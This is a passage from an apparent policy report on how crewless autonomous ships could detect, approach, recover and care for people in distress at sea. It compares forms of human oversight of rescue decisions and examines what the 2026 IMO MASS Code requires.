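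If a pass finds nobody, the planner lowers the probability that the person is in the water just searched. The size of the reduction depends on the detection rate the planner uses. Suppose the map gives a 40% chance that the person is in one square. If a pass with a 20% chance of detection finds nothing, that probability should fall only to 35%. If the planner wrongly uses a 97% chance of detection, the probability falls to 2% and the planner sends the ship elsewhere, perhaps away from the person. A detection rate from calm water can therefore do harm in a storm, even if the route planning works perfectly.

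These sensors also cover only a small part of the sea at a time. If the people from the fishing boat could be anywhere within three nautical miles of the estimated position when the container ship arrives, the search area is 97 square kilometres. At 12 knots, detecting people up to 337 metres away on each side, the ship would cover 15 square kilometres an hour and need six and a half hours to search the whole area.

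A drone could help find someone who has just fallen overboard. New Atlas' *Life-saving autonomous drone could find people who fall off ships* describes a prototype from the Technical University of Denmark that takes off from a moving ship and searches the most likely areas first. It would eventually also drop an inflatable life jacket with a GPS transmitter. The drone flies for about 30 minutes and can search up to one square kilometre, so searching 97 square kilometres would take 97 flights. In the Danish plan, the ship's crew would still send a rescue boat to pick the person up.

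### Approaching without running people down

At 12 knots the container ship covers 337 metres in 55 seconds, and a ship of that size cannot stop in anything close to that distance. IMO's manoeuvring standards allow a ship up to 15 of its own lengths to stop from full speed, which is three kilometres for a 200-metre ship. If the software first detects someone 337 metres dead ahead, the ship can only try to avoid them by turning, which swings its stern outwards, towards anyone close alongside. At 4 knots it would take nearly three minutes to reach the person, but the search would take three times as long.

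Collision-avoidance software can help somewhat in a rescue because it can already keep vessels away from other traffic. In MarineLink's *MARTAC T38 USV Completes 8-Day Autonomous Mission Offshore*, the American manufacturer MARTAC reports that its 38-foot uncrewed boat steered around fixed and moving objects off California for eight days and held its position about 400 nautical miles out. Waves averaged 1.5 to 4 feet and at times reached 10 feet. This is the manufacturer's own account, and a nimble twin-engined boat's performance is weak evidence of how a loaded container ship would perform. A rescue also requires nearly the opposite of collision avoidance, because the ship has to get close to a small, drifting object without touching it.

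The Lake Erie collision shows that staying in one place can be risky too. The uncrewed boat was in a holding mode and returned to set points by itself if it drifted outside a 150-foot-radius circle. A pilot ashore monitored it passively, which the NTSB judged insufficient for an area with so many pleasure boats. The NTSB also found that US waters had no industry-wide standards for collision avoidance by uncrewed vessels. A crewless ship standing by a casualty might have several fishing boats and rafts around it, so it would need to do more than keep its position.

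For now, software is probably safest in the approach when it limits what the ship can do. It could cap the ship's speed, keep the propeller from turning when someone is near the stern, and show the remote operator how far the ship will drift in the next five minutes. Choosing when to go in still depends on reading the swell and how the people in the water are behaving.

### The rescue off Oman

The first publicly known case of an uncrewed vessel recovering people in a real emergency took place off Oman early on 9 June 2026, local time. A US Army helicopter had come down in the sea with two crew. The US Navy sent a Corsair, a 24-foot uncrewed boat made by the American company Saronic, and both aviators were safe within about two hours.

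People did much of the work in this rescue. MarineLink's *US Navy Drone Rescues Apache Helicopter Crew* (2026) reports that a military spokesman said the drone boat was chosen because it was close and capable. ABC News' *Unmanned drone boat rescues 2 US crew members after helicopter downed* (2026) cites an official who said the boat located the two aviators, who were then able to board it. The boat carried them to another location on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them aboard. Nextgov's *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (2026) lists several other military units that helped.

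How much the software contributed is much less clear. DefenseScoop's *Autonomous Corsair maritime drone rescues US military pilots after crash near Oman* (2026) says the boat's sensors "likely helped" to locate the aviators. TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew* infers that automatic spotting and tracking would have helped, and notes that human operators stay in the loop through a data link while these boats operate. gCaptain, a shipping news site, adds that a Corsair can run by itself or under remote supervision and that details of the recovery remain limited. The public record does not establish whether software or a person watching the video found the aviators, or who steered the boat for the last hundred metres.

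The rescue shows that a boat with nobody on board can bring people out of the sea, though some conditions were favourable. The aviators were fit enough to board, the boat's sides were low, and a helicopter could reach them. The same spokesman told The Wall Street Journal, as TWZ reports, that the military had practised the scenario in exercises, "but not quite necessarily like this".

Rescuing the people on the fishing boat in the Indian Ocean would be harder for a Corsair. It can carry 454 kilograms (1,000 pounds), so six people averaging 75 kilograms would leave only four kilograms to spare. With a range of 1,000 nautical miles, it could not travel 700 nautical miles out and back. It also depends on a support organisation that a merchant ship in mid-ocean lacks. On a page from NIWC Atlantic, a US Navy engineering centre, an official named Varon says people underestimate "just how manned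 unmanned operations are".

Crewed merchant ships can do much more. The U.S. Coast Guard describes a rescue in a remote part of the Pacific in which two ships, the *Oluf Maersk* and the *Ricky A*, helped save 27 people. Within 11 hours of the distress alert, all were safe on the *Ricky A*, which then took them to Ecuador. At 75 kilograms each, their combined weight would have been over four times what a Corsair can carry.

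### Lifting people onto a large ship

The International Maritime Rescue Federation (IMRF), which represents rescue organisations, argued in 2024 that crewless ships must be able to recover survivors and should carry the equipment to do so. IMO's safety committee partly agreed in June 2025, deciding that such ships should be capable of assisting people in distress and would need a rescue plan, according to MarineLink's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025). Carrying out that plan would still require equipment, and most existing recovery equipment is designed for ships with someone on deck.

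| Equipment | What the survivor has to do | What the crew normally do |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder or net over the side | Grip it and climb several metres | Rig it and help people over the rail |
| Basket on a crane | Get in, perhaps with another survivor's help | Work the crane and steady the basket |
| Scoop net on a crane | Very little | Work the crane and lift the person out of the net |
| Small boat launched from the ship | Get over a low side | Launch the boat, pull people in and hoist it back |

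A ladder is the cheapest of these and the easiest to lower by remote control, but people weakened by cold often cannot climb it. Rescuers also try to keep people with severe hypothermia flat while lifting them, because lifting them out of the water upright can make their blood pressure drop dangerously.

A remote operator could work a crane by watching cameras, but the ship and the survivor move separately. In a three-metre swell with ten seconds between crests, the water can lift a person by nearly half a metre in half a second, and some satellite links take about that long to send a picture ashore and a command back. Cranes that compensate for the waves automatically would help, but somebody would still have to get an unconscious person into the basket.

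Carrying a small uncrewed boat is perhaps the most promising option for a large ship. A boat like the Corsair, kept ready to launch from the container ship, could cover the 40 nautical miles to the fishing boat in about 70 minutes at its top speed of 35 knots, while the ship would take three hours and twenty minutes. The aviators off Oman showed that survivors can board such a boat. Launching it in a swell and recovering it with six people aboard, with nobody on the ship's deck, is a separate engineering problem, which the rescuers off Oman avoided by using a helicopter.

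### Caring for survivors with nobody on board

There is little experience of this stage, since the aviators off Oman were soon aboard a helicopter. At 12 knots, the container ship would take more than two days to reach the nearest port. An emergency room like the one Halog proposes would meet most needs of healthy survivors if it also had heating and a toilet. Someone ashore would have to be able to unlock the room and keep the survivors away from the machinery. Cameras and a voice link could let a doctor see an injured person and explain to the others how to stop bleeding or treat shock.

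This depends on at least one survivor being well enough to follow instructions and sharing a language with the doctor, though translation software could help with the language. If all six people are barely conscious, none of them will be able to follow radio instructions to put on a dry blanket.

### Why rescues are hard to train and test for

Detection software learns from example pictures, but very few come from real rescues because the people involved are usually too busy to take good ones. Developers therefore stage scenes to photograph. *SeaDronesSee* (2021), a widely used collection of drone pictures, shows volunteers swimming in open water, some with life jackets. *Safety @ Sea* reports that one company's early training pictures showed people jumping into a pool. Developers can't ethically put an injured person into a storm at night to test whether a camera detects them. They can use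 a dummy, but it doesn't wave and has no body heat unless someone heats it.

More training pictures only partly solve this problem. New Atlas reports that ZOE's training material contains over 9.5 million labelled objects. A minute of video can yield well over a thousand nearly identical pictures, so variety in sea conditions, lighting and people matters more than the total number of pictures. *UAV-Based Person Detection with Frame and Event Sensors* summarises earlier drone studies and reports that detection depends strongly on altitude, camera angle, environmental conditions and whether the training data is representative.

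Testing has a similar problem. To be 95% confident that a system misses fewer than one person in twenty, testers need 59 trials in a row without a miss for each set of conditions. Three sea states, day and night, three water temperatures and three distances make 54 combinations, which would require 3,186 trials without a miss. Testers can run fewer trials by assuming that a system that works in a moderate sea will also work in a slight one, but they can't assume the reverse, and rescues tend to happen in the worse conditions.

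A regulator approves an autonomous ship to operate within documented capabilities and limits, called its operational envelope. Responding to a distress call can take the ship outside that envelope. It may have to slow down in waves it would normally avoid, or approach a boat it would normally keep a mile away from. A good record on ordinary voyages would be little evidence of how it would perform in these conditions. This is a reason to be cautious about the software, but not to assume that a person would do well, because human operators also have limited practice at such rescues.

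### Failures of decision and failures of equipment

A rescue failed because of poor decisions if an experienced master, with the same ship and the same information, would have saved the person. Otherwise, it failed because the ship lacked the equipment.

Detection can fail because the software makes a bad decision or because the equipment is inadequate. If the camera recorded a clear picture of a man waving and the software classed him as foam, a person checking the video might have saved him. If he was smaller than one pixel, nobody could have seen him in the video, and the ship needed a better camera or a drone. The approach can fail for the same two reasons. The software may drive the ship over a raft, or a ship with no side thrusters may be unable to hold its position beside the raft, whoever is steering.

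In recovery, equipment matters most. Suppose the container ship finds all six people and stops upwind of them while a skilled master watches through excellent cameras. If the ship has only a ladder and two of the six cannot climb, those two stay in the water. Neither requiring the master to approve every step nor letting the software act alone would change this.

Human oversight can improve a rescue only when a different decision is possible. Requiring a human decision but no lifting equipment might make crewless ships look safer without saving many more people. Decisions should still take the equipment's limits into account. For example, if a container ship cannot lift people who are unable to climb, its master should say so in the first message to the rescue coordination centre, so that the centre keeps looking for a ship that can.

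## Forms of human oversight a regulator could require

Where a different decision could save someone, a regulator has to choose what kind of human involvement to require. A rule that "a human must be in control" could mean that the master has to approve a turn before the ship makes it, or only that someone ashore has to be able to stop the turn.

Suppose the container ship is in mid-ocean at two in the morning, travelling at 12 knots, or about 370 metres a minute. Nobody nearby has sent a distress alert. A thermal camera detects a small warm shape 300 metres off the starboard bow, and the software reports a possible person in the water, but the shape could also be a dolphin or a patch of foam.

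### What the ship does and what people decide

On one ship, software detects a person in the water, estimates their drift, checks for traffic and plots a turn within a few seconds, but it may not alter course until the master agrees. On another ship, a remote operator steers by hand all night, but the camera software classes the same person as foam and never shows them on the operator's screen. The operator therefore cannot decide whether to stop for the person, despite having full control of the rudder.

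On the IMO's earlier scale, the hand-steered ship would be at degree three and the other close to degree four, but a person decides whether to turn back only on the more automated ship. A ship's level of automation is therefore a poor guide to how much control people have over a given decision, and a rule that mentions only automation could fail to address human control.

Researchers have tried to separate the degree of automation from the degree of human control. Rødseth (2022), in *Levels of autonomy for ships*, sets them out as the two axes of a matrix. *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors* also includes the complexity of the operation, and distinguishes responsibility on board from responsibility in a remote control centre.

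Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, argue that autonomy has no levels. People either can or cannot trust the automation to do a job unwatched under certain conditions. In this sense, an ordinary autopilot is autonomous while the operator knows that the sea ahead is clear, but merely automatic once there are obstacles, although it does the same thing in both cases. This matters for rescues because a ship that people can trust on an empty ocean may not deserve the same trust 50 metres from a swimmer.

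### What classification societies measure

Classification societies set technical rules for ships and inspect ships for compliance. One of the two scales in the American Bureau of Shipping's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024) divides each function into monitoring, analysis, decision and action. In a "smart" function, software does the monitoring and analysis, and people make the decision and act on it. In a semi-autonomous function, people and software share the decision and the action. In an autonomous function, software does all four, while people supervise and can override it.

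The other scale describes whether the supervisor is on board or remote, and whether they must pay attention continuously, at set intervals or only as needed. For example, a ship marked "AUTONOMOUS (NAV, RO2)" has navigation software that a remote operator checks at intervals.

The ABS scheme is more informative than a single number, but it would not determine what happens to a swimmer. ABS gives semi-autonomous and autonomous functions the same "AUTONOMOUS" label, so a regulator cannot tell from the label alone whether software or a person makes the decision. The supervision scale measures how often somebody checks on the function, and the ship's operating company chooses the interval. At 12 knots, a ship covers six nautical miles between half-hourly checks. ABS does not list search and rescue among its eleven categories of function, although it will consider other categories case by case,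 as it does ships with nobody on board.

Lloyd's Register, another society, initially used a single scale. Marine Link's *LR Defines 'Autonomy Levels' for Ship Design and Operation* (2016) reported that it had six levels, the highest being a fully autonomous ship that nobody needs to access during its mission. Maritime London describes a later set of "accessibility levels", apparently also from Lloyd's Register, in which the highest is AL5. At that level, the system needs no permission from anyone on board, and nobody on board can override it. A contract that asks for AL5 would need to name the edition, because AL5 was the second-highest level on the earlier scale. If the ship has nobody on board, it matters more whether someone on shore can override the system.

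### Five forms of oversight

Under approval, the system may not act until a person agrees. The ship sends a clip ashore, and the master decides whether to order the turn. To decide well, the master needs the clip itself as well as the software's assessment of it, along with the ship's position and any nearby traffic. There is no fixed limit on how long the master may take, but after five minutes the ship is a nautical mile further on. Approval works well against false alarms, because a person can often see that a shape is foam. It does not help people the software has missed, because the ship sends no clip of them, and it cannot catch a mistake in the manoeuvre after the master has agreed.

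A regulator could instead require that a person be able to veto the ship's decision, so that the ship acts if no one responds. For example, the ship might announce that it will turn back in 60 seconds, and do so unless a person stops it. That person has to know what the ship is about to do and whether there is a reason to prevent it. In a minute, a master might notice that the turn would cross another vessel's bow, but would probably not work out that the software had misjudged the drift.

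Rødseth and Wennersberg hold that an operator who can veto a proposed action is still in control, which is true if the operator is watching. If the operator has 60 seconds to veto but is busy with an engine alarm on another ship, the time runs out and the software makes the decision. A better test from the same paper is that automation can safely have control only if it can reliably predict that it will need no help for longer than an operator would take to understand the situation and step in. By the same reasoning, a 60-second veto gives real control only to someone who can understand the situation in less than 60 seconds.

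Under supervision with override, the ship turns at once and a person watching can take over. The supervisor has to follow events as they happen and know what the ship should be doing. In open water, they can cancel an unnecessary turn ten minutes later, having wasted only a little fuel, but when the hull is 30 metres from a swimmer they have seconds. This form can catch errors that approval cannot, such as a drift towards the swimmer that begins after everyone has agreed to the approach, but it is weak against errors that do not show on the screen.

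Override also depends on the link. In *Human-Centred Autonomous Shipping*, Lützhöft and Earthy describe how conventional ships rely on people as the designed backup. If the electronics fail, the crew can work valves by handwheel, but an empty ship has nobody aboard to do this. Supervision is also the easiest form of oversight to neglect. A supervised ship turns even if the operator has left the room, so nobody notices the absence, whereas a ship that needs approval will not turn, and somebody may ask why.

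A standing instruction is a rule that people set in advance and the software applies without asking again, such as "slow down and turn back for any shape that both cameras class as a person". The people writing it have weeks to do so, and it works without a satellite link. They need to know how often the cameras are wrong, and in what conditions. An instruction can prevent errors caused by tiredness, haste or a wish to keep to the schedule, but it cannot deal with situations its writers did not foresee, such as a man clinging to a floating container that the software classes as wreckage. Whether this counts as human oversight is debatable, because nobody looks at the actual case. The argument that it does is stronger if the master on duty has read the instruction, can suspend it and is accountable for its results.

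A review after the event comes too late to save the person in the water, but it can reveal patterns no single case would show, for instance that operators reject nearly every alarm just before dawn. Investigators may take months, and they need the original video, the alarms the software dismissed and a record of what the operator saw. They can also learn that the software missed someone if another ship later picks up a survivor who had been close to the autonomous ship's track. If nobody finds that person, there may be nothing to prompt a review.

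### The forms applied to the six decisions

The table follows the case through the six decisions, with a 60-second veto period throughout. In the fourth row, a second shape appears on the other side of the ship, and in the last row, the ship has a survivor on board.

| Decision | Approval | Veto | Supervision with override | Standing instruction | Review after the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
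| Divert (turn back) | Sails on until a person agrees to turn | Turns after 60 seconds unless stopped | Turns at once; a person can cancel | Turns for every alarm above a set score | Shows how many turns were for nothing |
| Decline (sail on) | Stays nearby until a person agrees to leave | Leaves after 60 seconds unless stopped | Leaves at once; a person can turn it back | Ignores every alarm below a set score | May reveal people the ship passed |
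| Approach and recover | Waits at a safe distance until a person agrees | Goes in after 60 seconds unless stopped | Goes in while a person watches | Goes in only below a set wave height | Can explain an injury |
| Choose between casualties | Waits until a person picks one | Heads for the nearer after 60 seconds unless redirected | Heads for the nearer at once; a person can redirect it | Always takes the nearer first | Tests whether "nearer first" saves most people |
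| Break off | Searches until a person agrees to stop | Stops after 60 seconds' notice unless told to stay | Stops; a person can send it back | Searches for a set number of hours | Compares the hours searched with survival times |
| Where to land survivors | Waits until a person names a port | Heads for the nearest port after 60 seconds unless redirected | Heads for the nearest port at once; a person can redirect it | Always heads for the nearest port | Shows whether the choice delayed treatment |

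The first two rows have opposite results when nobody answers the request for approval. A ship that needs approval to divert leaves the swimmer behind, while a ship that needs approval to decline a rescue stays. A regulator that requires approval for both must also specify what the ship does while it waits. Otherwise the ship will probably keep going, because it was already under way.

Approval and supervision work better together than alone when the ship approaches a casualty. A person agrees that the ship should go in, then watches and can stop the propeller. When there are two casualties, waiting for an answer delays help to both, so the ship might start towards the nearer one while somebody looks at the pictures. Requiring approval for the choice of landing port causes little delay, because the container ship may be two days from any port and can start in a sensible direction while it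 waits.

A search may go on for hours, so there is normally time to ask a person before ending it. Sixty seconds' notice would be too short for a decision to stop looking for someone. Ending the search after a fixed number of hours would not be much better, because survival depends heavily on water temperature and clothing, and a searcher may have just seen a life jacket.

### A ship that may start to help but may not decline

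A regulator could resolve the conflict between the first two rows by letting the ship start to help on its own but allowing only a person to decline or break off. In the night-time case, the ship would mark the position, slow down, turn back, switch on its searchlights and call the remote operations centre without waiting for permission. If the master looked at the clip and saw a plastic drum, the ship would resume its voyage. If nobody answered, it would keep looking. It would still have to stop at a safe distance from the swimmer.

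This option was devised for this report, not taken from a regulator or a classification society. It follows regulation 33 of SOLAS, under which a master must give a reason only for not going to help. IMO's MASS Code does not make this distinction. Under the Code, the master is also expected to approve any change to the voyage plan, which could get in the way because turning back for half an hour may well count as a change. A master could perhaps solve this by approving, before departure, a plan that already allows for such a turn.

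The main argument for the option is that a mistaken turn does much less harm than a mistaken refusal. With the second camera check described earlier, false alarms would take up just under four days of sailing in ten years, and the ship would have a good chance of finding the one person it passes in that time. A lost link or an inattentive operator would no longer have the same effect as a refusal. Investigators would also know whom to ask about the decision whenever the ship did leave.

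The largest weakness is the second check, which filters out false alarms. Without it, the ship would lose more than a week a year, which no owner would accept. But the check also rejects one real person in ten, and each time the ship fails to help without a person making that decision. Strictly, no ship that filters its alarms can satisfy the rule that only a person may decline to help. The best fix is probably to treat the filter's threshold as a standing instruction that a named person signs and the regulator tests.

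The human decision to decline may also become a formality. Only about one alarm in 210 is real even after the second check, so a master who rejected every alarm without looking would nearly always be right, but would leave the swimmer to drown when the alarm was real. *Autonomous Ships and Safety at Sea*, a white paper from the industry alliance One Sea, reports the view of Heather Maxwell, of the insurer Standard Club, that sometimes nothing can replace visual identification of a ship or person in distress. If that is the reason for involving a person, the rule should require that person to look at the picture before the ship leaves.

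The ship could also get stuck circling an empty patch of sea, possibly with a storm on the way, if the link fails for two days and only a person may break off. It would need permission to move away from danger, and to leave if the rescue coordination centre releases it. For distress alerts, another problem is that several crewless ships might turn towards the same beacon. The centre could release the ships it does not need, but an attacker's beacon would still draw ships off course until someone intervened.

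Despite these problems, this option seems better than requiring approval when the decision is whether to divert, at least in open water. Near a busy shipping lane, turning back suddenly could cause a collision, so the ship might do better to slow down, mark the position and call for help.

### What makes a mandate enforceable

UiT's *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* asks when a human can remain genuinely responsible if people, software, communications links and companies all share control. A regulator has to answer this precisely enough for an inspector to find a breach. A requirement for "appropriate human oversight" is too vague, because a company can nearly always argue that its oversight was appropriate. An enforceable mandate would have to specify seven things.

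1. The decisions covered. "Rescue" is too broad. The rule might cover declining, going within 200 metres of a person and breaking off, and it should state whether filtering out an alarm counts as declining.
2. The responsible person and their qualification. The rule should name one role for each ship at any moment, and make clear whether the remote operator may answer for the master. A certificate in navigation does not show that someone can recognise a head in a thermal image, so the rule might also require an examination on pictures taken at night.
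3. The response time. It should run from the moment the alert appears on the screen to an informed answer. If pressing "acknowledge" stops the clock, operators will press it and then start thinking. Fjortoft and Rodseth (2020), in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, make a related demand of designers, that the interface must leave people enough time to understand the situation.
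4. The number of ships per person. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects one operator to oversee several ships on long ocean crossings. Rødseth and Wennersberg assume a maximum of six, based on a research project called MUNIN, with other staff to take over complicated incidents. A limit of six would be misleading if it left out those other staff.
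5. The default on silence. For the night-time case it might be "turn back, stay within one nautical mile and call the rescue coordination centre". The same default should apply when the link is down.
6. The record kept. It should include the original video, the software's score, what appeared on the operator's screen, the answer and the reason for it. It also has to include alarms that the software dismissed, or nobody will be able to count the times it declined by itself.
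7. The test passed. Inspectors could feed staged alarms into ordinary night watches without warning. If an operations centre answered 29 of these in a row correctly and on time, they could be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than one in ten under the same conditions.

These terms depend on one another. Suppose an operator has six ships, each ship raises one false alarm a day, and each alarm takes five minutes to settle. If the alarms come at random, about once every ten days one will arrive while the operator is still dealing with an alarm from another ship. Alarms would overlap more often in rough weather, because waves set off several ships' cameras at once. A company that met a two-minute response time with one ship per operator might fail it with six, so the test has to use the number of ships the company intends to assign to each operator.

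A regulator could write figures into the rule or let each company propose its own. DNV's *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* explains that the Code relies on companies to demonstrate safety through a structured risk assessment. This approach suits response times and the number of ships each person oversees, which may reasonably differ between a ferry route and an ocean crossing. It is less suited to the ship's default action when no one responds, because a rescue coordination centre that calls a crewless ship and gets no answer should not have to look up which company runs it to know what it will do next.

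## What the 2026 MASS Code and national rules require

The MASS Code calls for a human master at all times, with the means to intervene, and has a short chapter on search and rescue. It does not specify which rescue decisions the master must take in person, or set one rule for what every crewless ship does when nobody answers a rescue coordination centre. For now, much depends on the state where the ship is registered.

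### A voluntary code for cargo ships

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code at its 111th session (MSC 111) in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. It covers cargo ships on international voyages. The U.S. Coast Guard puts the minimum size at 500 gross tonnage, although the resolution that adopted the Code invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable. The Code excludes passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service, so it would not have covered the Navy's Corsair off Oman.

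Even a large cargo ship comes under the Code only if its flag state considers compliance with SOLAS and other instruments impracticable or insufficient. IMO wrote nearly all of the Code with the word "should", and a ship does not break international law merely by ignoring it. However, the duty to assist comes from UNCLOS and SOLAS, which remain binding, so a company cannot avoid it by ignoring the Code.

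Schuler's report and MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships* both describe levels of autonomy, but the Code's definitions do not include these levels. The ship's certificate comes with a record that lists who or what performs each function in each phase of the voyage, who supervises it, and where they are. Search and rescue can be one of these functions, so the record may be more useful here than the ABS labels. For example, an inspector could learn from it that software starts a diversion in mid-ocean while an operator in another country supervises.

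Part II of the Code contains principles that apply in all cases, including those on human oversight. Part III sets goals for particular functions and includes the chapter on search and rescue. A flag state may agree to waive chapters of Part III.

### What the Code expects of the people in charge

Paragraph 1.3.5 of the Code includes among its objectives requiring human oversight and control of the ship's operations, with people and autonomous systems working together effectively. Under section 8.7, the crew and remote operators who manage the ship should be able to understand the information the system gives them, supervise it, check its decisions, and intervene or override it. The section covers only what they should be able to do, and it qualifies even that, since operators check decisions "as appropriate" and override "if required". If an operator could have checked the software's decision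 to sail past a swimmer but was looking at another screen, the company could argue that it had complied.

Paragraph 8.7.2 is much more demanding. Because operating without human interaction has limitations, the people in charge should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome of the task. Taken literally, this means an operator with three ships must never be too busy with an engine alarm on one to take over another as it approaches a raft. A company would have to either give each operator very few ships or keep a colleague free to step in at any moment.

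The next paragraph calls for a human master who is responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene when necessary. Neither the software nor its programmers can therefore be the master of a ship that follows the Code. The paragraph does not prevent the software from making decisions that the master will have to answer for.

Under paragraph 8.7.4, the crew or remote operator should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control. Under section 10.7, the software should give operators accurate and timely information, let them check its performance at any time, and let them take over within a time that minimises risk. For navigation, section 16.5 adds that the override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides. Otherwise, a fault that makes the ship steer towards a raft might also disable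 the override.

Paragraph 13.4.3 of the Code provides that when an emergency alarm sounds, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control until the emergency is over. It is less clear whether the paragraph covers someone else's emergency. The Code's examples of alerts, such as failing equipment or a loss of power ashore, concern the ship and its operations centre. But these are in addition to the alerts used on conventional ships, which include distress calls, so it would be sensible to read the paragraph as covering distress calls too.

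Section 14.2.1, which contains the rules on where the master works and on having only one master at a time, also covers the change of shift. A new master should have enough time and suitable procedures to understand the situation before taking over. If the container ship's master is due to go home during the search for the fishing boat, the handover should therefore wait until the next master fully understands the situation, although the same section also calls for enough rest to avoid fatigue.

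This section says the master should be physically on board if there are "crew or persons on board", which causes a problem in a rescue. Once six fishermen climb onto the container ship, it has persons on board, but its master is still in an office thousands of miles away. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, because the rescue chapter provides for survivors to talk to an operations centre on shore. The requirement probably applies to people the company planned to have on board. But it should include an exception for survivors, because otherwise a cautious company could use it as a reason not to take anyone aboard.

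The Code's rule that the master approves changes to the voyage plan comes closest to requiring a human decision in a rescue. The navigation system should also alert the master when circumstances require a departure from the plan. The provisions on avoiding collisions have no approval step. Software could therefore turn the ship at once to avoid hitting a fishing boat, but might have to wait for the master's approval before turning to rescue the people on it. The ship would then continue on its planned route if no one answered the alert.

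### The rescue chapter clause by clause

Chapter 21 is less than a page long. It sets the goal of ensuring that the duties and tasks of search and rescue "are fulfilled", then lists four functional requirements.

Under paragraph 21.2.1, the master should comply with the requirements of SOLAS and other international law on assisting people in distress. This confirms that the master has this duty even on a crewless ship, and that it includes going to the rescue. The paragraph does not specify how the master must comply. A master who is awake and ignores a distress alert has not complied, but one who approves a standing instruction to turn towards every alert may well have, even if asleep while the ship turns.

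Paragraph 21.2.2 calls for a plan and procedures specific to the ship, both on board and at its operations centre, that enable the master to assist "when obligated to do so". SOLAS already requires a ship to have a plan for recovering people from the water, and the Code extends this requirement to the centre. For the container ship, the plan might name who speaks to the rescue coordination centre, who operates the crane, and who watches the operator's other ships in the meantime. The Code lists none of these tasks, so plans could differ widely in detail and still pass.

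The equipment clause, 21.2.3, is the strongest of the four. Under it, the rescue equipment on board should be safely usable with or without a crew present. A rope ladder that a seafarer has to unroll and tie to the rail would fail, but a ladder that an operator can lower from shore would pass, even though two of the six fishermen could not climb it. The clause covers equipment "provided on board" and does not specify what the ship must carry, how many people it must be able to lift, or in what waves. In a footnote, IMO refers to the SOLAS regulation on recovery plans and to its own guides on recovery techniques and cold water, which a strict inspector could at least cite.

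The last requirement, 21.2.4, is that survivors should have safe accommodation until they reach a place of safety. They should have information, a way to communicate with the operations centre, and access to whatever the ship provides for their safety. The requirement does not list heating, food, water or medical supplies. A locked deckhouse that opens by remote control and contains a radio would meet the detailed points, but would be hard to call safe accommodation for people who had spent hours in the sea. The general requirement for safe accommodation therefore protects survivors more than the detailed points do.

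Those two points are the only "expected performances" in the chapter. Under Part III, a ship meets a functional requirement if its design meets all the expected performances attached to it. The first three requirements have none. Read strictly, any design would pass them, which cannot be right, so the flag state has to supply its own standard or rely on other IMO instruments. The chapter on fire has 16 expected performances, including one that a second alarm should sound automatically at the control stations and throughout the ship if nobody acknowledges a fire alarm. The rescue chapter has no equivalent for a distress alert that nobody answers.

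A flag state may also waive the chapter when it approves the ship, depending on the ship's functions and how the company plans to operate it. This is reasonable for a ship with a full crew and a remotely operated engine room, which does not need a crane that works by itself. But a flag state might be tempted to waive the chapter for a crewless ship on a short coastal route, reasoning that lifeboats are close by. The master's duty under SOLAS would still apply, even though the ship would not be equipped to carry it out.

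An outsider could have difficulty discovering this. The certificate has a box beside each chapter of Part III. The flag state ticks the box if other instruments are inadequate and the ship complies with the chapter. An empty box beside "Search and Rescue" might mean that the crew on board can carry out search and rescue in the usual way, or that nobody can. The accompanying record should list authorised departures from the rules, but a rescue coordination centre looking for a ship is unlikely to have a copy.

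### How the rescue chapter came about

The chapter followed a dispute over how much help crewless ships should give to people in distress. One proposal at IMO would have let them give only limited assistance. There is a reasonable case for this, since requiring recovery equipment could make small crewless ships uneconomic. The International Maritime Rescue Federation opposed the proposal, and at MSC 110 in June 2025 the committee agreed that the ships should be capable of assisting people in distress.

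"Capable of assisting" could satisfy either side, because dropping a life raft is assistance. The adopted text is closer to the federation's position. IMO would have little reason to call for rescue equipment that works without a crew, and for somewhere safe to put survivors, if it expected crewless ships to leave people in the water. But the federation also wanted ships to be required to carry the equipment, and the text does not clearly require this. A supporter of limited assistance can still read the chapter as covering only what happens if a ship has the equipment and if someone gets aboard.

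The final debate did little to clarify this. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records five general views that delegations expressed before the adoption, and none mentions rescue. One was that the human element must remain central, with effective oversight in every mode of operation. Another was that the draft was mature and substantial new matters should wait until states had some experience using it. The Cook Islands partly disagreed and thought the human element had received too little attention in the draft.

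### What the text leaves open

The seven terms of an enforceable mandate set out earlier make a useful checklist for the Code.

| Term | What the Code contains |
|---|---|
| Decisions covered | The master approves changes to the voyage plan; no list of rescue decisions |
| Responsible person | One human master at a time; remote operators qualified to at least the standard for seafarers |
| Response time | "Ample time", without a figure |
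| Ships per person | No limit; each ship has its own manning document |
| Default on silence | A fallback state if the ship leaves its envelope; no default for an unanswered distress alert |
| Record kept | Data for at least 30 days, including automated decisions |
| Test passed | Surveys and full-scale trials; no staged distress calls |

The Code's strongest provisions cover the responsible person and the record. Its logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct what the software decided, which would let investigators count the alarms it dismissed. However, thirty days is a short time to keep them. If the ship missed a swimmer on the first day of a three-week crossing, the record could disappear nine days after it reached port unless someone had reported the person missing by then.

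The lack of a response time is easier to defend. Ten minutes may be ample for a ship 40 nautical miles from a casualty but useless for one 300 metres from a swimmer, so a single figure for every ship and decision would usually be wrong. But the Code could have required each company to propose figures for particular decisions and the flag state to test them. Without those figures, a company and an inspector can disagree about what "ample" means only after someone has taken too long to respond.

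IMO relies on a procedure to control how many ships a centre operates. A centre that operates several ships needs a manning document for each one, plus an overall watchkeeping plan that every flag state involved has to approve. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the flag state may need to review the assumptions behind the approval. This could work well if flag states look closely at what happens when two ships need help at once. The risk is that owners can choose their flag, and a state that allows ten ships per operator will be cheaper than one that allows three. IMO notes that Japan told MSC 111 about trials with four vessels and two remote operations centres, so it will be some time before there is experience with large numbers of ships per centre.

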